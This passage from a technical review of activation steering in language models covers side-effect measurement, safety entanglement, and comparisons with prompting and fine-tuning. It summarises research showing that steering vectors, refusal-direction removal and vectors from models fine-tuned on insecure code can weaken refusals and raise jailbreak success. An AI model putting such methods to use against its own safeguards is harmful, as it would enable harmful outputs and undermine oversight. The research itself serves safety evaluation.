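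Some of the drop in accuracy may come from missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required tag, and incoherent responses often omitted it. Such responses would still be useless to a user.

They expect similar feature-based methods to behave similarly, but they tested only one tool, with the feature values it selected. Steering Target Atoms, which also selects features, reduced accuracy less in its own tests. Feature steering therefore risks a large loss of accuracy but does not always cause one.

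### The cross-effect matrix

A test plan can only find the side effects that someone thought to include. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of behaviours. It covers 67, including empathy, use of analogies, caution about numbers and strictness in refusing, and measures how steering for each one changes all the others.

They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 contrastive pairs and added it at every token. They tested the vectors on 16 prompts from each of six settings: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because some changes are visible only in certain settings. A change in refusal, for example, is visible only on prompts the model might refuse.

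For each vector, Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact. They then generated four responses per prompt at each of five strengths in that range. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated nearly all the behaviours from 1 to 4. For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the ratings, whose slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the strength, ᾱ is its average and s is the rating. The average slope over all prompts is one entry of the cross-effect matrix. Its row is the steered behaviour and its column is the measured one. Multiplying the entry by the width of the range gives the total change in rating.

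Suppose that steering for empathy at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 gives humour ratings of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6. The slope is (2.6 − 2.0)/2 = 0.3. The strengths span a range of 2, so the total change is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points.

Some vectors did not change the behaviour they targeted, so Ong and colleagues dropped those vectors' rows but measured all the columns for the rest. They counted an entry as significant if it passed a statistical test corrected for testing thousands of entries at once.

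| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Median size, in rating points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering for one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed nine. The largest side effect in that model came from steering for clear explanation of policies, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

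Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. That control was limited to six combinations, but 0.007 is far smaller than 0.20. Ong and colleagues also rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, and the two versions ranked the entries similarly, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86.

One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model. It ranges from longer, more helpful-looking answers, with examples, unrequested suggestions and background for learners, to short, punchy ones. Many vectors for quite different behaviours shift the model's answers along this range.

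Overlap between the rating definitions does not explain the pattern. In ratings of unsteered text, the largest pattern accounts for only 9% to 10% of the variance. Response length alone explains at most 19% of the side effects.

The pattern is useful for planning tests, because a team that steers for detail or brevity should expect related behaviours to change together. It is less useful for safety. The safety behaviours in the two Gemma models mostly changed in ways the pattern does not capture, so they need to be tested separately.

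### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

A natural shortcut is to compare steering vectors. If the vector for one behaviour points in nearly the same direction as the vector for another, adding the first should also produce the second. Cosine similarity measures this, and it has an obvious limit:

cos(v_A, v_B) = cos(v_B, v_A)

A symmetric measure gives the same forecast for the effect of steering for A on B and of steering for B on A, but the actual effects often differ. When they have opposite signs, the measure cannot get both signs right. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure made it less thorough. In the three models, 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions had opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs).

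At least 74% of these pairs agree in sign, so opposite signs are only part of the problem. On behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but the best version varied by model, so choosing it would require the measurements that the forecast is meant to replace.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

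Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour enters as a steering vector v_A, which describes the push. The measured behaviour enters as a linear probe r_B, trained to predict B's rating from activations a few layers later. Between them is a matrix W, fitted to predict the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. The forecast is

effect of A on B ≈ (Wv_A)·r_B

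W carries the push forward to the later layer, and the dot product measures how far the push moves the activation in the probe's direction for B.

Two steering vectors can affect each other's behaviours in opposite directions. Suppose the vectors arrive at the later layer as Wv_A = (1, 0) and Wv_B = (0, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The effect of A on B is (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, while the effect of B on A is (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1. The cosine similarity between Wv_A and Wv_B is zero, so from that alone one would expect neither vector to affect the other's behaviour.

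The probes and W need 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, while the full matrix needs about 128,000 steered ones. The method also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector, because it needs only a probe.

Ong and colleagues tested it by flagging the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects. The predicted sign was correct in 68%, 78% and 71% of these cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct in 50% to 58%.

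That is a real improvement over guessing but barely one over cosine similarity, which was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases it flagged. In every model, the difference between the new method and cosine similarity could be due to chance. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. But repeating the measurement would give about 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the ranking remains unpredicted.

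It is even weaker at finding the largest effects, since the flagged tenth contained only about a fifth of them. Averaging how much each behaviour had moved under other vectors worked better, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. But this requires someone to have already measured the matrix of effects.

The forecast is therefore a quick way to decide what to test first, but it is not enough to approve a vector for use. All the results also depend on ratings by language models. Two of these models agreed closely, but when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the researchers' own standard for only four.

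### Entanglement between safety behaviours

The ratings in the cross-effect matrix mostly describe style and conduct. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) use established safety tests instead. Their benchmark, called SteeringControl in an earlier version, has 18 datasets in nine groups: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. They used five methods to steer three models with two to eight billion parameters. Each time, they targeted refusal, bias or hallucination and measured the other groups as well.

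They score the target effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

averaged over the target's datasets. Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.125. They call the side effects entanglement, and score them as the root mean square of the changes on all other datasets:

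entanglement = √( average of (steered − unsteered)² )

If steering raises one score by 0.10, lowers another by 0.10 and leaves a third unchanged, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.08. Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses. But it also makes a method that improves other behaviours look as entangled as one that harms them, so the individual changes still need to be checked.

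All five methods substantially changed behaviours they were not targeting. Social behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging users to keep chatting, were the most fragile and worsened by up to 76%. Removing the refusal direction, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, also lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with political statements by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

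The political result is a good reason to test every model separately. There was no obvious reason to expect that reducing hallucination would have a political effect, and the direction of that effect differed between models.

By default, Siu and colleagues discard any layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This is a sensible first check, but it can miss changes that appear on other prompts, such as requests for a product recommendation or a moral opinion.

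### When standard checks pass and safety fails

Steering for a trait unrelated to refusal can weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for nine traits, such as openness, sycophancy and a preference for short-term rewards. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, both plain and with simple jailbreak wording.

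With jailbreaks, steering raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others. On plain requests the change was usually below 15 points, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed most of the effect.

A vector that made the models safer against attacks also made them refuse many more harmless questions, and one that weakened safety made them refuse fewer. The less safe model would therefore score better on a test that measured only how often models answer harmless questions.

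There was little sign of damage on MMLU. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points in four of the six models, but fell by as much as 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and rose by as much as 12.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. The small changes are weak evidence that steering is harmless, because Gemma 7B scored 22% without steering, which is below chance, and had almost no room to fall. On TriviaQA, a second knowledge test, the scores of all four Qwen models were identical to the last decimal under every vector reported. This is surprising, given that steering moved MMLU by 12 points, and suggests that the test was not picking up the steering at all.

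Li and colleagues trace the safety changes to overlap with the refusal direction. With one of the two jailbreak wordings, a vector's cosine similarity to this direction correlated strongly with its effect on attack success in five of the six models (−0.92 to −0.95). The more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more attacks succeeded.

Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. Across roughly 50 vectors per model, the correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02. The results may conflict because Li and colleagues counted successful attacks for nine traits, while Ong and colleagues rated how strictly a model refused across ordinary and borderline prompts. With only nine traits, a few extreme vectors can also produce a very high correlation.

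Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered again. The safety change shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model, much less than expected if that part were the main cause. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may rebuild the part that was removed. Weak overlap with the refusal direction is therefore no evidence that a vector is safe, though strong overlap is still a reason to worry.

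Goyal and Daumé studied a case in which the researcher already knows which side effect to watch for. They used five methods to steer four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the main comparison, each method was also designed to keep the models refusing harmful requests, either through its training examples or by making the steering vector orthogonal to the refusal direction. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the difference-of-means method.

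| Model | Harmless questions answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +10 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | +1 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

The last column shows that safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 points, even though the results in the first five columns are nearly ideal. The orthogonal vector caused one of the smaller drops in most models, but in Llama 3.1 8B safety still fell by 25 points.

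The GSM8K column again warrants caution because Gemma scored zero without steering, so steering could not lower its score. Goyal and Daumé attribute the zero to the required answer format and report that more lenient marking also showed no loss.

They suggest that the failure occurs because jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. In a plot of the activations, disguised requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region therefore makes it more willing to answer both harmless and disguised ones. Including plain harmful requests as a safeguard when building the vector does little to prevent this, because their activations lie in a different region.

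### Vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models

The side effects so far came from vectors with fairly innocent aims. A more serious case involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026, who are not the developers of BiPO) examines whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model that has not been fine-tuned.

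Researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code and recorded how each one's activations differed from the original's on the same coding prompts. They then added the average difference to the original model's activations and gave it harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. They measured the share of requests that drew a response both harmful and coherent.

That share was below 5% in every original model. Steering raised it to between 11% and 62%, higher than in the corresponding fine-tuned model in all 12 comparisons. The steered responses also contained less stray programming content. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports had a similar effect in the one model tested.

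As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful responses, and nearly all the text stayed coherent, so the content of the fine-tuning data appears to matter. The control is imperfect because they did not scale the two vectors to the same length, and a shorter vector would have a weaker effect. The model fine-tuned on secure code did itself give harmful responses to 10% to 15% of requests, so fine-tuning can evidently weaken safety in ways that the average difference in activations does not capture.

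Cao and colleagues also measured "misalignment" narrowly, as compliance with harmful requests. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models gave hostile or power-seeking answers to open-ended questions, and some of those models still refused harmful requests. The result from Cao and colleagues shows that a vector from one narrow subject can weaken refusal across many subjects, but not that the model has acquired bad aims of its own.

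The effect also seems to vary with the details of the setup. In the small experiment on bad medical advice described earlier, adding a similar vector to a clean model made its advice hardly more unsafe than adding a random vector did. Anyone who takes a steering vector from a fine-tuned model should test it on topics far from the subject of the fine-tuning.

### Whether gates, weaker steering or finer targeting would help

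Defenders of steering can argue that most of these studies applied a fixed vector to every input, and that a more careful method would do less harm. Researchers have tested parts of this argument.

Gates like FineSteer's clearly protect ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, but there is less evidence on whether they limit wider side effects. SteeringSafety includes a version with a CAST-style gate, but the studies of cross-effects, disguised requests and vectors from fine-tuned models used no gate.

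A gate would also probably help less in those cases, because it protects only the inputs on which it stays closed. If an operator wants every answer to be concise, the gate has to stay open and prevents none of the side effects of steering toward concision. A gate for harmless questions that sound dangerous would have to stay closed on disguised harmful requests, but Goyal and Daumé found that the activations of such requests are close to those of harmless ones.

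Reducing the steering strength does more to preserve fluency than to limit side effects on behaviour. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, at low strengths, the damage to ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, but the side effects in the cross-effect matrix grew roughly linearly. Halving the strength would therefore roughly halve both the side effects and the target effect, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Ong and colleagues limited each vector to strengths that kept the text intact, and still found dozens of side effects per vector.

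Finer targeting has been tested most directly, with modest results. Removing the refusal component from a vector left at least three quarters of the safety change, and making a vector orthogonal to refusal did not prevent losses under jailbreaks. Auto Steer changes only selected features, yet it caused the largest loss of MMLU accuracy among these studies. Methods that steer single heads, neurons or dimensions might do better, but their developers have mostly used the same tests that the models in Goyal and Daumé's study largely passed.

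## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning also have side effects, so steering's side effects are a reason to avoid it only if another method achieves the same result with fewer. Steering also overlaps with fine-tuning, since some kinds of steering are exactly equivalent to changing the model's weights.

### Steering written as a change in the weights

At the end of a feed-forward block, the model multiplies a vector z by a matrix W, adds a bias b if it has one, and writes the result to the residual stream. Adding a constant vector λv at that point gives

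(Wz + b) + λv = Wz + (b + λv)

so the steered model is identical to an unsteered one with the bias b + λv. Cui and Chen make the same argument for a vector added before the matrix, where it changes the bias by λWv. The equivalence requires steering at every token, because a bias acts on every token. A vector that acts on the model's answer but not on the user's prompt has no fixed counterpart in the weights.

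Removing a direction changes the matrices instead. If r has length 1, removing it from an activation gives

h′ = h − r(r·h) = (I − rrᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The residual stream is a sum, so it has no component along r if none of its parts has one. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, therefore write the removal into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the stream with

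W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

These matrices are the table of token vectors, the output matrix of each attention block, and the second matrix of each feed-forward block. With r = (1, 0) and W = [1 2; 3 4], the new matrix is [0 0; 3 4], so the first number in its output is always zero. Any biases need the same change.

The matrix I − a·rrᵀ, with a between 0 and 1, weakens the direction without removing it, and I + a·rrᵀ amplifies it. Like AUSteer's scaling, amplification cannot start a behaviour that has no existing activity to amplify. Adding a constant vector can start one, but Glass and colleagues point out that the vector cannot be built into a weight matrix. This is consistent with Cui and Chen's result, which involves a bias, because a bias is separate from the weight matrix. Llama models have no biases at these points, so an engineer would have to add one.

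LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A equally few rows. In the smallest version, B is a single column p and A a single row q, and LoRA adds

BAz = (q·z)p

to the output. This is a steering vector p whose strength, q·z, depends on the input. AlphaSteer's linear gate has the same form, except that it reads the residual stream instead of the input to one matrix.

No fixed change to a linear layer can reproduce a non-linear gate. Suppose a gate adds v when some number x in the input is above 0.5, and otherwise adds nothing. Changing the layer's weights and bias changes its output by an amount that is a straight-line function of x. If that amount is zero at x = 0 and at x = 0.4, it is also zero at x = 1, where the gate adds v. However, one extra neuron in a simple feed-forward block would compute the same term as Heyman and Vandeputte's gate, max(0, w·h + b)v.

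Fine-tuning can therefore, in principle, do anything that adding a constant vector or removing a direction can do, as long as the model has the right bias terms. Any advantage of steering must come from needing less data or computation, or from having fewer side effects. Prompting instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds tokens for the attention heads to process, so its effect can differ at every token.

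### AxBench and the methods that overtook prompting

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning at bringing 500 concepts into a model's answers, using an overall score for concept, relevance and fluency. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, and both beat every steering method available at the time. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features did worse than steering with a plain difference of means.

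The ratings come from a language model. When five people each scored 30 of the responses, their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the language model's. The language model is therefore about as good a judge as another person, but people do not agree closely on these ratings, so small differences between methods mean little.

Yang and colleagues confirmed with SteerScope that several later steering methods outscore prompting on AxBench's measures. Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt steering replacement, in the version with a gate at every layer (A-PSR), had a higher overall score than prompting in both Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. Other methods beat prompting only on the concept rating. In the 9B model these included RePS; HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate a vector from a description of the concept; and FLAS, which moves the activation in several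 small steps. Their overall scores were lower than prompting's because their answers were less relevant to the question.

AxBench measures side effects only by relevance and fluency, so a method could score highest on it and still make the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak.

### How SteerScope compares the methods

SteerScope keeps AxBench's task and adds many more measures. It has 15 in all: the concept rating, eleven measures of side effects, and three that test how a method depends on its training data and whether it works in other languages. The side effects are changes in:

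- relevance and fluency
- accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, MATH and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks
- instruction following
- two measures of social bias
- jailbreak success and refusal of harmless requests

Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale, so a fall in relevance from 2.0 to 1.6 counts as 0.2 and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven losses. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one test can offset a loss on another.

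The 23 methods include two kinds of prompting. In the main one, Prompt Steering, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an instruction for each concept, which the model receives before the user's request. The other inserts the concept's name into a fixed sentence. The baselines that change weights are LoRA and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains all the weights on example responses. Single-layer methods act at layer 20 in both models.

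Methods with an adjustable strength were tested at many strengths, usually 14, so the comparison does not depend on one setting. The composite side effect generally grew with the target effect. Whenever an activation method had a stronger target effect than Prompt Steering, it also had a larger composite side effect. At the strength with the best overall score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, which is like losing 11 or 12 percentage points on every test.

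The next table gives more detail for 50 concepts that suit ordinary text. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows the share of the overall gain that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. LoReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning, learns a low-rank change to the activations at four layers.

| Model and method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain | Kept in other languages |
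|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 92% |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 95% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 94% |
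| SFT | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 83% |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 80% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 96% |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 88% |

Prompt Steering lost the least relevance of the six methods in both models. A-PSR beat it on the overall score by including the concept more often, but lost four to five times as much relevance. Difference of means scored far lower. In the smaller model, it lost about as much relevance as LoRA but included the concept much less often.

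The SFT rows deserve less weight than the others. To save computation, Yang and colleagues trained SFT on only 20 concepts, of which 13 appear in the smaller model's results and 15 in the larger model's. The other methods might have scored differently on those concepts alone.

### Whether the result depends on the weights

The comparison counts all eleven side effects equally, but someone running a mathematics tutor would weight them differently. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in an appendix with a million random sets of weights for each of three assumptions. For each set, they checked whether any method had both a stronger target effect and a smaller composite side effect than Prompt Steering.

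With nearly equal weights, no method beat Prompt Steering in either model. When every combination of weights was equally likely, Prompt Steering remained unbeaten in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. These figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1% when most of the weight fell on a few measures. A team that cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a better method than prompting by comparing methods on those measures directly.

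Being unbeaten in this sense is a fairly weak property, and it does not make Prompt Steering the best choice for someone who needs a stronger effect and can accept the drawbacks. A-PSR is useful in that case. The percentages also reflect uncertainty about the weights but not about the scores, because they are calculated as if the measured averages were exact.

The task favours prompting because it is easy to describe in a sentence and the models have had extensive training in following instructions. Results might differ for a target that is hard to put into words or that a user is trying to override. Steering also had to use one strength for all concepts, although the best strength often varies between them.

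SteerScope shows that steering often fails to beat a good prompt, but it does not show how well a carefully tuned LoRA would do. It tested LoRA at a single strength, on one set of matrices in four layers, and trained it only on responses that contained the concept. LoRA's overall gain was smaller in the larger model (0.69 against 0.80), where its learning rate was more than five times as high. Different settings might well have improved LoRA's results.

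### Small training sets and other languages

A prompt needs no labelled examples, which matters when data is scarce. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave each learned method 24 labelled responses per concept instead of the usual 144, but kept the strength chosen with the full data. They repeated this with five random selections of examples. The table gives the average gain in the overall score.

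| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| SFT | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With so few examples, A-PSR no longer beat the prompt in either model. Its result also depended on which examples it received. In the smaller model, the gain for a given concept typically had a standard deviation of 0.12 across selections of examples.

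A separate test measured how much of its full gain each method recovered when given between 6 and 72 labelled responses. In the 9B model, difference of means and HyperSteer recovered a relatively large share with a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA, FLAS and ReFT-r1 needed more. Difference of means involves little learning, so it reaches its maximum gain quickly, but that maximum is low. HyperSteer starts from a network already trained on many other concepts.

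Changing the language of the instructions usually left the concept in place but made the answers worse. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods with a substantial effect, and fluency fell more for nine of them. In the smaller model, difference of means raised the concept rating by 0.31 in both English and the other languages, but it lowered relevance by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the others. In the larger model, LoRA lowered relevance by 0.19 in English and 0.51 in the other languages. Testing only whether the target behaviour still appears in other languages would miss most of this damage.

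### Ratings from the literature

SteerScope leaves out cost, ease of use and reversibility. Ostermann and colleagues rate the methods on all three, drawing on earlier papers, and describe their ratings as indicative rather than definitive. In the table, "mixed" can mean that the evidence conflicts or that researchers have barely studied the question.

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering by differences | Steering by optimisation |
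|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Generalisation | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Specificity | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Computation | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Data needed | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Composability | Good | Poor | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Ease of use | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
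| Reversibility | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

Controlled experiments do not support all of these ratings. Ostermann and colleagues call difference-based steering specific partly because contrastive activation addition lowered MMLU scores by only 2% to 4%. But SteerScope, which tests every method on the same tasks, found that difference-based methods generally have worse side effects than prompting or learned interventions for the same target effect. The good rating for reliability applies to prompts like those used to build the vector, and even on such prompts, Tan and colleagues found many questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

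The ratings are more useful for the practical criteria, where the differences are larger and easier to check. But they still group methods that need very different amounts of resources.

### Computation and storage

The simplest steering vectors are quick to build. Cui and Chen contrast their runs of under two minutes with hours or days for reinforcement learning, though they did not time a comparable reinforcement learning run. The better steering methods lose much of this speed advantage. In SteerScope, A-PSR made 15 passes through its training data and LoRA made 24, and both had to compute gradients.

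A prompt requires no training, but the model has to process its extra tokens, which take up space in the context window that the user's text could use. Adding a constant steering vector takes almost no extra computation, and if the vector is stored as a bias term, the model only has to apply that bias.

A steering vector is also small. Cui and Chen give a size of under 10 kB for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with about 50 MB for an adapter trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights during training. That ratio of about 5,000 depends on the adapter's size. The sizes below assume 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number.

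| What has to be stored | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 8 kB |
| Rank-4 LoRA on four square matrices | 131,072 | 262 kB |
| A vector and a gate at every layer | 262,176 | 524 kB |
| A full copy of seven billion weights | 7 billion | 14 GB |

A gated vector at every layer, as in A-PSR, takes up twice as much space as a small LoRA. Both are tiny compared with a full copy of the model, so storage is a good reason to avoid full fine-tuning but not to prefer steering to LoRA.

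### Reversing and combining changes

An operator can switch a steering vector, a prompt, or a separate LoRA adapter on or off for each request. Full fine-tuning is less convenient to undo, but anyone who kept the original weights can reload them. Its poor rating for reversibility reflects the time and storage this takes.

Steering can become harder to reverse when it is built into the weights. If the edit adds λv to a bias, subtracting λv restores the old value exactly. But removing a direction from a matrix erases one component of each column, and restoring it requires the original weights or a saved copy of what was removed.

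There is little evidence on combining several changes with any of these methods. Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA as composable because researchers have merged separately trained adapters, but they also say that combining adapters cleanly remains difficult. They rate prompting as good on this measure because a prompt can contain several instructions, but that does not guarantee that the model follows them all. SteerScope steers towards one concept at a time.

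Cui and Chen combined steering with prompting. They put ten questions that the model had got wrong into the prompt, with the correct answers, and built a steering vector from the errors that remained. Steering alone was not consistently better than the examples alone, but adding it to the examples raised accuracy by a further 3.2 points on social bias, 4.3 on moral judgement and 16.7 on the two alignment tests. This suggests that the vector corrects errors that the examples do not.

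They also tried steering a version of Vicuna-7B that another group had fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. Steering the original model raised accuracy by 22% on average, while fine-tuning raised it by 9%. Steering worked about equally well with or without the fine-tuning. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general because it comes from one publicly available model, and a better training run might have closed the gap.

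Cui and Chen suggest that steering has another advantage over prompting, because users can often trick a model into revealing its system prompt but cannot extract a steering vector that way. They did not test this, and hiding an instruction does not make the resulting behaviour harder to override.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Some methods use steering to decide how to change the weights. Steer2Edit, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Steer2Edit*, starts from a difference of means for each attention and feed-forward block. It then edits the matrix W of each attention head and each neuron that writes to the residual stream:

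ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂, also scaled to length 1. Substituting k̂ gives

ΔW = (λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀW

which has the same form as amplifying or weakening a direction. The difference is that each head or neuron gets its own strength. To set it, Steer2Edit computes g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output, and uses

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

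where ρ limits the total size of the edits and α controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets zero. The method amplifies components that already push towards the behaviour, suppresses those that oppose it and ignores the rest. It needs no gradients, and the edited model runs like any other.

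Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation methods at matched performance on ordinary tasks. On average, it beat the best one by 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Steer2Edit also seems to do more than make a model refuse everything. When Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about 66% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, ordinary steering stopped 60.5% of attacks and Steer2Edit stopped 88.1%.

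Steer2Edit reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks much more in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the share of attacks refused from 73.9% to 98.2%, while average accuracy on three ordinary tests fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. The edit affects every request, including arithmetic problems, much like steering without a gate.

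Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the positive examples used to build the vectors. Full fine-tuning gave roughly the same trade-off as activation steering, and a rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. They attribute the LoRA result to limited capacity, but the algebra suggests a different cause. All the heads in a layer share the same v̂, so their edits add up to a rank-one change to that layer's output matrix. The same is true of the neurons. A rank-one LoRA on these matrices could therefore represent the Steer2Edit solution, but training evidently did not find it. The training set was small and contained only positive examples, whereas Steer2Edit's vectors came from both positive and negative ones.

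### Subtracting weights, and steering during training

Fierro and Roger's *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) applies the idea of a contrastive pair to whole models. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract one set of weights from the other:

W′ = W + k(W₊ − W₋)

Changes common to both copies, such as a shift towards the style of the training data, largely cancel out, as in a difference of means. The number k works like a steering strength and can be negative. Fierro and Roger found that the method's effects often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than those of activation steering before general abilities declined. They also used it to undo part of the sycophancy that fine-tuning for another task had introduced. The method is closer to fine-tuning in the compute it requires, since it needs two training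 runs for each behaviour.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compares steering during training with steering afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned models on data that made them more malicious, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and built a vector for each trait. Subtracting the vector while the fine-tuned model generated text reduced the trait, but MMLU accuracy fell as the steering strength increased.

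The alternative was to add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. This helps partly because λv, acting as a bias, already pushes the activations towards the trait, so less change to the weights is needed in that direction. Once the vector is removed, the trait is weaker than it would otherwise have been. In these experiments, steering during training limited the unwanted traits and preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering afterwards. This method requires control of the training and knowledge of which trait to guard against.

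### Whether later fine-tuning undoes the edit

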